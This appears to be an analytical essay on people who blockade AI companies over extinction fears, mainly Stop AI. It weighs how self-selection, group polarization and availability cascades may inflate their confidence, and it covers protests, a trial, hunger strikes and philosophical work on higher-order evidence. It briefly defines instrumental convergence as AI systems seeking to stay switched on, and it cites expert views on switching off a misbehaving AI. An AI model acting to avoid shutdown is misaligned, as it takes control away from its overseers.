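# Self-selection and group polarization among people willing to break the law over AI risk

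## Who has broken the law over AI risk, and why their confidence is in question

Since 2024, a small number of people in San Francisco have blocked the doors of artificial intelligence companies because they believe advanced AI could kill everyone. Some have gone to jail for it. Most of the protesters belong, or once belonged, to a group called Stop AI. They fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. Sam Kirchner, one of the group's founders, told the broadcaster KQED in 2025 that nobody can prove such a system will stay safe forever, and that it might one day want something that leads to human extinction, much as humans have wiped out less intelligent species.

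Some eminent researchers take the risk from AI seriously, but very few people have concluded that they should break the law over it. Those few are self-selected, so they probably differ from other worried people in several ways, and they may be more certain. Many also spend much of their time with people who agree with them. Self-selection and like-minded company could each leave them more confident than the arguments warrant, though neither shows that they are wrong.

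### Two groups and their rules

Stop AI grew out of PauseAI, a larger and more cautious organisation. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to halt work on the most powerful AI systems. It now has chapters in many places, including a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore. PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters requires nonviolence, compliance with local, regional and national law, and cooperation with the police. The group counts property damage as violence and forbids its volunteers to chain themselves to doors, block gates or trespass.

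Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met on PauseAI's Discord chat server. They thought the group's approach was too weak for the emergency they saw, and they wanted civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI.

Stop AI, the newer group, demands more than PauseAI and allows tactics that PauseAI does not. PauseAI wants a temporary pause in training the strongest systems, while Stop AI's proposal calls for governments to ban AGI permanently. Stop AI describes itself as a "non-violent civil resistance organization" and uses direct action, which here means protest that interferes with its target, such as a blockade, instead of asking others to act. Both groups rule out violence, and both disowned the man accused of trying to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026.

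Stop AI has also antagonised people who share its fear. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in November 2025, describes a Stop AI protester who jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists, a movement that funds much AI safety work, and called a speaker a murderer. The group has also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, although few writers have campaigned harder against the race to build AGI. These disputes bear on the group's confidence because people who accept that AI might cause extinction but reject blockades are well placed to argue with those who blockade, and Stop AI is on bad terms with many of them.

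Stop AI is a very small group, with four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to a report in The Register cited by Techdirt. In December 2025, KQED described it as mostly a small group who had once lived together in a house in West Oakland. The founders' membership is unclear. Kirchner left in November 2025 after allegedly assaulting a colleague, and has since disappeared. Stop AI wrote in April 2026 that it had removed both founders the previous year, yet Reichstadter stood beside the group's organisers at a press conference in June 2026.

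### The blockades

Stop AI's first blockades were at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which has been the group's main target. According to a court notice that Stop AI posted for its supporters, Kirchner and Reichstadter faced trial for blocking the road outside one OpenAI building on 12 September 2024 and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October.

The best documented blockade took place on Saturday, 22 February 2025. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles at OpenAI's headquarters, and several members sat down in front. The offices were closed, so the blockade can't have stopped much work. OpenAI called 911. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, a prosecutor's account and so not a neutral one, reports that officers told the protesters they were on private property and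 could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain. The blockade differed from a lawful protest with the same signs and message in its interference with the business and the protesters' willingness to take the legal consequences.

A judge later barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises. In December 2025 he announced on X that he would keep protesting there. The next day police arrested him outside the headquarters for allegedly violating the order and took him to the county jail. He wrote that the days left to stop the race to superintelligence were "dwindling rapidly".

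The most recent blockade was on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that more than 100 people demonstrated at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Police arrested at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

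Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher who had sat in front of the chained door, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She and her co-defendants, Kirchner and Reichstadter, had never denied blocking OpenAI. They wanted a jury to hear about the risk of human extinction from AI. In November 2025, a member of their defense team walked on stage at a public event to serve Altman with a subpoena. A judge quashed the subpoena the following month.

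They planned to use the necessity defense, under which a court excuses an illegal act if the defendant committed it to prevent a more serious harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported on 1 June that Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue this defense. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail, guessed she would get about 30 days, and said she was not worried.

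The necessity defense is difficult for anyone who plans a protest in advance. In a 2026 case about animal activism, which the Animal Legal & Historical Center summarises, a California appeals court held that the defense was unavailable because the defendant had premeditated his actions and was not responding to an imminent emergency. But the court also held that he had a constitutional right to tell the jury that he honestly, if mistakenly, believed necessity justified his actions. Such a belief could show that he lacked the specific intent that some offences require, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of the charges against Kaufmyn.

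Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor who has long warned about AI, testified as an expert witness, but the jury still convicted Kaufmyn. Local News Matters reported on 10 June 2026 that the jury found her guilty of unlawful assembly, of failing to leave when police ordered a riotous crowd to disperse, of interfering with a business, and of trespassing in order to interfere with it. Kaufmyn said the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans".

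On 22 June she announced her sentence, which Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports. She was given 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day inside earned two days of credit. She also received fines, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. According to Mishaan, the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds. Kaufmyn began her term in August. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, which broadcast her voice from the jail, introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting the development of AI. Reichstadter had been in the same county's jail eight months earlier, so that is true only if it means jailed as a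 sentence after conviction.

A court may ask whether a defendant's belief was honest. That is the easier question here, because people who accept jail for a belief generally hold it. A verdict doesn't settle whether they are more confident than the evidence justifies.

### The hunger strikes

Some protesters have also gone on hunger strike. This is not in itself illegal, but it is relevant here as evidence of the same intensity of belief, sometimes in the same people who have broken the law.

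On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He asked for a meeting with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and for Anthropic to stop developing the technology and use its resources to end the global race. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* also covered two men who began fasting a few days later outside Google DeepMind in London. One, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors. The other, Denys Sheremet, continued, and he and Reichstadter encouraged each other by video call. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days without a reply from Amodei, saying his body was beginning to shut down.

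A new hunger strike began outside Anthropic in late November 2026. Elliot Callender, 22, wants the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists further demands, including that Anthropic spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender named eight conditions and promised to stop if Anthropic or anyone else met one of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Several people fasted with Callender on Thanksgiving, and the strike reached its tenth day on 2 December.

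### How few they are, and what they fear

These events involved few people and do not amount to a general revolt against AI. About 20 people came to each of Kaufmyn's two press conferences in June 2026. Police arrested three protesters after the February 2025 blockade, by Transformer's count, and four after the November 2026 blockade, which drew more than 100 people. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Most people who share the fear write, do research, lobby or march. ControlAI, for instance, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, briefs lawmakers and holds no demonstrations.

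Much of the other protest against AI has nothing to do with extinction. On the day of the San Francisco arrests, police in New York arrested at least four people who had done nearly the same thing, rushing to block the door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, reports that the organisers feared for workers' pensions if an AI bubble burst, and that protesters objected to military and surveillance uses of the technology. Common Dreams (2026) reported that students who gathered outside OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 talked about jobs and clean drinking water. Residents who fight data centers are mostly worried about the environment. None of these people needs a view on whether AI will cause human extinction, so doubts about how that belief spreads do not apply to their concerns.

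A single protester can also have several motives. Kaufmyn said from jail that AI systems "may kill all of us", and in the same statement she blamed AI for surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the killing of Palestinians in Gaza. The crowd at Anthropic in November had equally mixed worries, ranging from a financial bubble to models that their makers cannot control, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). If Kaufmyn came to think extinction much less likely, she would still have several other reasons to sit in front of a door. The question here concerns only the belief about extinction, and the people for whom it is the main reason to break the law.

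### Putting the question precisely

A *credence* measures how confident a person is in a claim, as a probability from 0 to 100%. For example, someone who thinks an even-odds bet on rain is fair has a 50% credence that it will rain.

Percentages are awkward for tracking changes of mind, because a move from 50% to 55% takes far less evidence than a move from 94% to 99%. *Log-odds* remove the difficulty. They are the natural logarithm of the odds,

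log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the credence. A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.2. At 50% the odds are even and the log-odds are 0. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are +2.2. The advantage of this scale is that independent pieces of evidence add up on it. Suppose someone learns a fact that is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Her log-odds rise by ln 3, or about 1.1, wherever she started. That carries her from 50% to 75%, or from 90% to 96%.

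Two processes could raise a credence without any such fact. *Self-selection* occurs when people choose whether to join and stay in a group, so that its members are not typical of those who considered the question. If only the most alarmed tenth of an audience returns for a second meeting, the average credence in the room jumps although nobody has changed their mind. Stop AI's history fits this pattern, since its founders were the people for whom PauseAI was not enough. *Group polarization* is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme form of their shared view after discussing it. For example, five friends who each think a disaster is 60% likely might talk for an evening and leave thinking it is 75% likely. A handful of activists who share a house and a cause are an obvious group to check for this effect, but their living together does not prove that it occurred.

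Learning about these processes gives a person *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how reliable her judgment is rather than about the question itself. A doctor who realises she has been awake for thirty hours has learned nothing new about her patient, but she has a reason to recheck the diagnosis. The *discount* is the amount by which a person lowers a credence on learning that selection or group discussion helped to produce it. Someone who drops from 90% to 75% has applied a discount of 1.1 in log-odds. A discount of 2.2 would leave an activist who began at 90% undecided, at 50%, but one who began at 99% would still be at 92%.

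No survey has recorded the credences of the people who sat in front of OpenAI's door. In 2025 Kaufmyn spoke of "a credible risk of human extinction" within one to three years, without giving a probability, and Stop AI members often cite the 20% chance given by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some of them may therefore be acting on a credence well below 90%. The high figure is still the useful one to examine, because people who are nearly certain are the most open to the suspicion that their confidence is inflated.

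Suppose a woman is 90% sure that AI will bring catastrophe, and is ready to chain a door shut because of it. She then learns that self-selection and group polarization affect people like her. One view is that she should discount her belief heavily, because she would probably have become this confident among like-minded people whether or not the danger was real. Another is that she should discount it little or not at all, because the arguments are as good as they were before she learned who else accepts them, and people who dismiss the danger have selected their company too. A third is that she should restrict what she does whatever she believes, because a rule that lets people break the law whenever they feel certain enough also lets people break it when they are certain and wrong.

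## The case for a large discount

It is possible to think the protesters sincere, intelligent and perhaps right about AI, and still to think that most of their certainty comes from somewhere other than the evidence. The argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, so people who estimate it make large errors, some too high and some too low.
2. Anyone who ends up under arrest has passed through several filters first, and people who overrate the danger pass each one more easily than people who underrate it.
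3. The arguments she met along the way came mostly from people who were looking for arguments on one side.
4. Since joining, she has talked mainly with people who agree with her, and such talk tends to raise confidence without adding evidence about AI.
5. Someone with this history would therefore probably be almost certain of catastrophe whether or not catastrophe was likely.
6. A certainty that she would have reached either way is a poor guide to the truth, so she should fall back to roughly what informed people outside the group believe.

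The protesters' confidence, taken by itself, is weak evidence. A few dozen people are sure enough about extinction to risk jail, but many millions have heard the warning, and a few dozen of them would probably become that sure even if it were false. Since their certainty is about as likely whether the warning is true or false, it should barely change an outsider's estimate of the risk. A protester has also read the arguments, so the discount applies to her only if self-selection and group discussion have distorted how she judges them.

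### From first hearing to arrest

Self-selection begins before anyone joins a group. Most people who hear that AI might kill everyone find the idea far-fetched and move on. A few find it gripping, partly because of the quality of the argument and partly by accident, such as hearing it from a friend they admire. The people who go looking for more are those whom such accidents made receptive to the argument.

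*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length from a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell about how people drop out of a debate as it goes on. In Trammell's model, an argument's apparent strength is its true strength plus a random error that averages zero. People who find the first round of arguments too weak stop listening. The rest raise their remaining objections, hear a second round in reply, and again decide whether to stay. After a few rounds, most of those still listening believe the claim, and they can truthfully say that most people who have engaged with the arguments agree with them. But the later arguments reached only people who had found the earlier ones strong enough to keep listening. Trammell says that if people were picked at random and made to hear every argument, most would remain unpersuaded.

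An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people hear up to three equally good arguments for a claim, and only those convinced by one argument hear the next. One hundred of them have a temperament that suits this kind of argument, and each has a 90% chance of accepting any given one. The other 900 each have a 20% chance. The first argument convinces 270 people, or 27% of its audience. The second convinces 117 of those 270, or 43%, and the third convinces 80 of those 117, or 68%. To the people who remain, the case seems to get stronger with each argument, even though the third is no better than the first and the figures would be the same if the claim were false.

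A long argument makes things worse. If a case has ten steps and 90% of people accept each one, only about 35% accept all ten. The other 65% reject different steps, and nine people in ten think any given sceptic was wrong to reject hers. Trammell calls the believers' position "extremely secure-feeling". They know that most people who engage agree with them, and that nearly everyone who has heard the answer to a given sceptic's objection thinks the objection is mistaken.

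Joining a group and accepting arrest are cruder filters, because they require sacrifice. Someone who puts the risk at 10% over the century might sign a petition, but someone who puts it at 80% within five years is more likely to give up her weekends or risk the year in jail that Kaufmyn faced. The greater the sacrifice, the higher a person's estimate of the risk normally has to be before she acts, and people who overestimate the danger meet that threshold more often. If the doubters later leave, the average estimate among those who remain rises again, an effect known as evaporative cooling.

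Jail also selects for courage, free time and a certain attitude to the law, and to that extent it doesn't select for error. Trammell's assumption that errors average zero is a more serious weakness. The filters guarantee that those who get through are more alarmed than the audience that first heard the argument, but not that they are more alarmed than they should be. If people in general underrate the danger because it sounds like science fiction, the same filters could select a group whose views are closer to the truth. Noosphere89 adds that in fields where a few exceptional people do most of the important work, outsiders will struggle to tell a small group that is right from one that is wrong because of how its members were selected.

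### Bad critics and missing critics

Activists often point out how poor the objections they hear are. *Do Not Start Arguments You Cannot Finish*, an essay by someone who attends PauseAI meetups in Britain, describes a keen young member explaining the danger to a man who had hardly heard of it, while the author, who had "heard it all before", listened with growing fatigue. A member who has a ready answer for every newcomer will naturally conclude that the objections are weak, even if people with better ones went home without stating them.

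Raemon, a LessWrong user who replied to Noosphere89, still thinks the quality of the criticism is good evidence about the case for AI risk. Raemon held back from accepting that case for a while, suspecting that a clever arguer could make it sound convincing even if it was false. Raemon's mind changed over four years, partly because critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, seemed not to address the main points. *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* argues that most critics of any idea, true or false, criticise it badly because they have little time to spend on it. This is a convincing explanation for the average critic but less so for the ablest ones, since someone should eventually be able to refute a false claim.

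A group can also drive its critics off. In a thread that Noosphere89 reproduces, 1a3orn compares some movements to advance-fee scams, in which an implausible first letter helps the scammer by putting off people who would have seen through the later ones. A movement that repels sceptics early, even unintentionally, will meet fewer counterarguments afterwards, and its members may take this as a sign that they have won the argument. A Stop AI protester called a conference speaker a murderer from the stage, which does not encourage critics to stay and disagree.

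Self-selection affects who hears the arguments out, so a careful protester could try to get around it by ignoring who agrees with whom and weighing the arguments herself. The forecaster Nuño Sempere gave a reason why that might not be enough. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he objected to estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly because of how people discover and spread the arguments behind them. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into finding arguments against. In the discussion that followed, he remarked that no equivalent institute pays people to argue against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which pays people to make the case that AI is dangerous.

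Sempere quoted a member of his forecasting team who compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Many more people work full time at defending Christianity than at refuting it, so the published arguments will often seem to favour it, even to a fair-minded reader. Likewise, people whose first reaction to AI risk is that it's nonsense rarely make a career of arguing against it. If asked for their reasons, they will give a few half-formed ones, which specialists can rebut. Those reasons might have been much harder to answer if they had spent years developing them. This is also the best reply to Raemon, because a false claim can survive for a long time if its ablest opponents are working on something else.

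If Sempere is right, a protester could weigh every available argument perfectly and still go wrong, because some of the arguments she should consider do not exist. But he was describing a debate that may have changed since. He called his post a reaction to a worldview he had met between 2016 and 2019, and his doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive soon have held up poorly. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that incentives elsewhere, above all among the engineers who build AI, push in the opposite direction. Sempere also thought the danger was real. He put the chance of doom at around 10%, far below the estimate of a protester at 90% but still well above zero.

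### What the company adds

People who have come through the same filters then spend time together. Sunstein (2002), in *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, gives three reasons for group polarization. Members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. They adjust their positions to keep their standing with the others. They also become more confident, and therefore more extreme, when they find that others agree. He adds that groups that start out extreme are likely to shift further than moderate ones.

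The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later applied the idea to people on the edge of breaking the law. In *Going to Extremes* (2009), he asks the reader to suppose that enclaves inclined to rebellion or violence have cut themselves off from everyone else, and says that they "might move sharply in the direction of violence" as a result. He offers no measurement of such a group there. The same chapter also gives a reason to doubt that the idea applies here. American federal judges generally vote in a more partisan way when they sit only with colleagues appointed by the same party, but colleagues made no difference to their votes on abortion, capital punishment and national security. Sunstein's explanation is that judges feel too strongly about those subjects for anyone to change their minds. Someone who was already prepared to go to jail when she joined may be like those judges. In that case talk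 has added little to her confidence, and the argument for a large discount has to depend on the filters.

Repeating a fear can also raise people's credence in it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Each time somebody voices a fear, it comes to mind a little more easily for everyone who hears it. Some of them repeat it because they assume the others know something, and some because they would lose friends by disagreeing, and the repetition makes the fear more familiar and seem more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an *availability cascade*.

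Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where chemical waste lay buried. They imagine a resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting, and whose neighbours include some who agree with her. As the weeks pass she meets fewer of them, reads fewer sceptical editorials, and starts to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. When she gives in, the remaining doubters have one fewer ally. A cascade can also stay local, inside "a core of activists who share a political objective". One such activist believes passionately in the anti-nuclear cause because all her friends oppose nuclear power and keep the danger vivid for her. This is very close to what the large-discount view suspects is happening, with AI in place of nuclear power, among a handful of protesters sharing a house in Oakland. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, uses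 cascades and group polarization together to help explain why whole cultures and nations fear different things.

Fortune applied the idea to AI in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, got 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about 1 million. The public mood had changed far more than the argument, largely because people had turned against data centers. Lichtenberg suggests that a cascade may also have contributed, and points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason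 to believe Coxon more than Sharma.

That article is about the general public, and activists who were blockading OpenAI in 2024 can't have got their fear from a 2026 post. The post may have made them feel vindicated, though, and they should resist that feeling to the extent that it comes from the number of views. Some of the feeling is reasonable, because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger has seen things that the protesters have not, and his employer has a great deal to lose, so his statement is evidence and doesn't just repeat what they already believe. But the probability it supports may be far below 90%.

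### The abolitionist objection

The six premises also describe an American abolitionist of the 1850s. Few people shared his view, he had chosen his company, he read newspapers written by committed abolitionists, and he broke federal law if he sheltered people fleeing slavery. If he had adopted roughly the view of informed white Americans outside his circle, he would have concluded that slavery was regrettable at worst and no reason to break the law. Something must be wrong with an argument that leads to that conclusion.

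The parallel is common. The Uehiro Centre's *Closing down comments* notes that people once dismissed abolitionists, feminists and gay rights activists as shrill, but it mentions them alongside climate sceptics, whose example shows that being dismissed does not make a group right. Researchers who study these group processes do not think they are always harmful. Kuran and Sunstein include the struggle for black civil rights in their examples of cascades. Sunstein says some ideas that deserve a hearing would never emerge without a degree of isolation, because low-status people often keep quiet in mixed groups.

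One reply is that the abolitionist had a moral conviction that slavery is wrong, whereas the AI protester has a prediction that AI will kill everyone. People who make predictions should worry about what has biased them.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related distinction in 1983, when protesters were breaking the law over new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. According to Commentary's *Beyond the Law*, he separated disobedience on principle, which he thought the law should treat leniently, from disobedience over a policy disagreement. He concluded that breaking the law over the missiles was very hard to justify. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply with the same title as Dworkin's paper, disputes that conclusion. The missile protesters are the closest precedent for the people outside OpenAI, because they also feared mass death and their fear also depended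 on a contested judgment about where a technology would lead.

John Rawls likewise tied civil disobedience to principles of justice, as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience* explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* records the criticism that this is too narrow, since people may also disobey for other legitimate values, such as security. But Rawls and Dworkin were asking when a person may break the law, and a line drawn to answer that question may not settle how sure she should be of her belief.

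Philosophers call a view *conciliatory* if it tells people to move towards those who disagree with them and seem equally competent. There is no agreement that moral convictions are exempt from this demand. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* examines whether conciliatory views bear differently on moral and non-moral beliefs. One worry is that these views would leave everyone agnostic about most of morality, which seems absurd, but Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, argues that no such absurdity follows. *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016) holds that conciliatory views cannot satisfactorily explain why people may stand firm in certain moral disputes. Explaining it by the bad moral judgment of one's opponents could license dogmatism. A blanket exemption for moral convictions would also have protected those of slaveholders.

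So the reply fails as it stands. An abolitionist had better grounds for confidence than the mere fact that his belief was a moral one. He had met the opposing case. Quillette's *No, Jonathan Haidt Is Not Like a Slavery Apologist* (2019), an opinion piece, points out that abolitionists never seriously questioned anyone's right to defend slavery, while slaveholders tried to stop Congress from even hearing abolitionist petitions. On that account, the slaveholders had the more closed enclave and should have discounted their confidence more. The abolitionist also needed very little inference. He could see the sales and whippings, and it is a short step from them to the wrongness of slavery. The forecast that AI will cause extinction takes many steps, about machines that nobody has yet built, and Trammell's filter does the most damage to long chains of inference.

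Abolitionists made forecasts as well as moral judgments, and their forecasts deserve no special protection from doubt. John Brown was right that slavery was an abomination. But when he seized the federal armory at Harpers Ferry in 1859, he expected enslaved people to rise up and join him in large numbers, and they did not. A friend who told him to doubt that forecast would have helped him without casting doubt on his view of slavery.

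The objection also applies to forecasts that involve no moral conviction. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a world in which global warming is a serious problem and the few people who say so are treated as fanatics. Applying the large discount would lead those people to doubt a correct forecast, which looks like a mistake in hindsight. It is a smaller mistake than applying the discount to the abolitionist, because a forecaster who drops from 95% to 60% can still warn people, and whether her 95% was justified depends on what she knew at the time. Kuran and Sunstein also note that the same social process can keep people calm about very serious dangers. Falling back to what outsiders believe is therefore good advice only if the outsiders have better reasons for their calm than the protesters have for their fear.

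Besides their forecast, the protesters have a moral conviction that nobody may expose everyone else to a serious risk of death without asking them. Coxon's phrase about gambling with lives expresses this conviction. A person can hold it whether she thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone is 90% or Sempere's 10%. A heavy discount would remove her certainty about the outcome, but she would still have a reason to object to the gamble.

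## The case for a small discount or none

Temperament may affect who goes from first hearing about AI risk to being arrested over it, but so may knowledge. If AI were likely to cause a catastrophe, the people who had studied the question longest would tend to be the most worried, and a group that attracted them would be alarmed for a good reason. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% after years of reading can tell her critics that they have read less. She might add that anyone willing to read both sides can undo the effects of selection, that how a belief arose doesn't show whether it is false, and that sensible people can grow more extreme by talking to those who agree with them.

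### Do the people who know most worry most?

In a survey of 111 AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked them how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less inclined to think people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field also asked about *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

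Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That may be right, but Trammell's filter would produce the same pattern, because engineers who find the first argument gripping go on to learn terms like "instrumental convergence" and those who find it silly don't. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but nobody treats that as evidence for astrology.

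The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. And the most concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue by the same logic that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs people who learn about the danger without choosing to. Field ran a small experiment of this kind within the survey, giving each participant one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, the expert witness at Kaufmyn's trial. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that left out existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern afterwards, but the shift was small enough that it could have been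 chance. The only part of the survey that avoids self-selection therefore gives hardly any support to the idea that information produces worry. It doesn't refute the idea either, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

The sample was itself selective. About one in ten of the 1,090 people who received the email replied, and Field concedes that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came through the same Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Their average scores are all exact sevenths, so apparently only seven of them answered those questions.

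An activist can still cite the survey against critics who have never encountered the arguments, but it doesn't support putting the risk of catastrophe at 90%. In the survey, 77% of all the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but someone who puts the risk at 5% could agree with that, and the survey didn't include a question about probability.

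### Bensinger's answer to Sempere

Sempere worried that some arguments against AI risk do not exist because nobody has been paid to develop them. In his reply, Bensinger accepted that selection affects which arguments people hear, but considered it a minor factor. Selection affects every widespread claim to some degree. For example, people presumably assert long sentences a little less often than short ones, but nobody concludes that they cannot judge a long sentence. Bensinger argued that if both sides of a question have had plenty of advocates for decades, a reader can correct for selection by spending longer looking for the less popular side's best arguments, rather than staying undecided no matter how strong the case looks.

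He also objected to counting how much people have written on each side. A biased group would write a lot about the dangers of AI, but so would a group that had noticed a real danger. A critic who wants to discount the writing needs to explain why people would have written it even if the danger weren't real.

Bensinger tried to give such accounts himself and found that they did not all point towards alarm. Most academics had an incentive to ignore the subject. Journalists gained from both frightening and exciting stories. Among effective altruists in 2010, talk of AI killing everyone sounded crankish. By 2023 their leaders and funders were worried, and the comfortable position was a medium probability, lower than MIRI's. He added that in some groups of friends, people will think you stupid if your p(doom) is below 90%. Stop AI has quarrelled with effective altruists and so escapes the pull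 towards a moderate number, but members who live together might easily form such a group.

His best evidence came from the history of MIRI, which was founded to reach AGI as fast as possible. Its founders moved among technology enthusiasts and had strong social reasons to stay optimistic. Yet within a few years Yudkowsky reexamined his assumption that AGI would turn out well and dropped it. As a result, according to Bensinger, MIRI later lost its first big donor, Peter Thiel, who came to find it too gloomy. Social pressure can't explain this change of mind, because it went against the views of the people around him. Selection might explain some of it, since enthusiasts who thought equally hard and stayed enthusiastic did not found a movement and are harder to notice.

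Bensinger worked on MIRI's communications, so he had an interest in the outcome, but readers can check the reasoning without trusting him. It holds for arguments that already exist but is less useful for those nobody has worked out yet. There are probably fewer of those now, because many more researchers work on AI and the companies have the money and motive to pay for a good argument against alarm.

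An activist who is still at 90% after reading that case has answered much of Sempere's objection, but only if she read it carefully and not just to collect rebuttals. An activist also can't simply adopt MIRI's confidence. Bensinger said that other people lacked some of his evidence, and that he didn't think everyone should be as pessimistic as he was.

### "You only think that because your friends do"

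Remarks like this confuse two meanings of "because". White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with someone who believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers the name Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a reason for it. A protester's friendship with another protester may have caused her belief without being a reason for it, but the arguments she heard from that friend might still be good reasons. Dworkin similarly argued that someone who discovers that her upbringing inclined her towards a belief that the evidence supports can put this down to luck and keep believing it.

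*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes a case that can be turned into a formal argument for no discount. A pilot works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles, and is confident of it. Ground control then tells her that for several minutes she has had hypoxia, which spoils a pilot's reasoning while everything seems normal to her. Before take-off she would have said that the state of her brain has no bearing on what the gauges show about the fuel, so under standard probability theory she should ignore the warning. By the same reasoning, once a protester has taken all the arguments about AI into account, the fact that she lives with other protesters has no bearing on the chance of extinction. This is a serious argument, but few people would trust a pilot who ignored the warning.

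She could instead treat her own reasoning as an instrument that might be faulty. Suppose she starts with a credence *p*, and her reasoning gives the right verdict with probability *r* whichever way the truth lies. If the verdict is yes, her new credence should be

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

When *r* is one half, this comes to *p*, the probability she started with. A protester who was at 10% before she studied AI and reached 80% reliability would be entitled to 31%. To get from 10% to 90%, she would have to be right about 81 times for every time she was wrong. The calculation is harsh because it treats years of reading as a single yes-or-no judgment. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* also argues that the method fails when people are unsure what rationality requires. Still, someone who applies no discount is assuming that her judgment is very reliable on a subject where few forecasts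 can be checked yet.

Philosophers have mostly argued about a milder case, that of G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between *analytic* sentences, which are true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried"), and *synthetic* ones, whose truth depends on the world. Harvard students tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he apparently did so because he had gone to Oxford.

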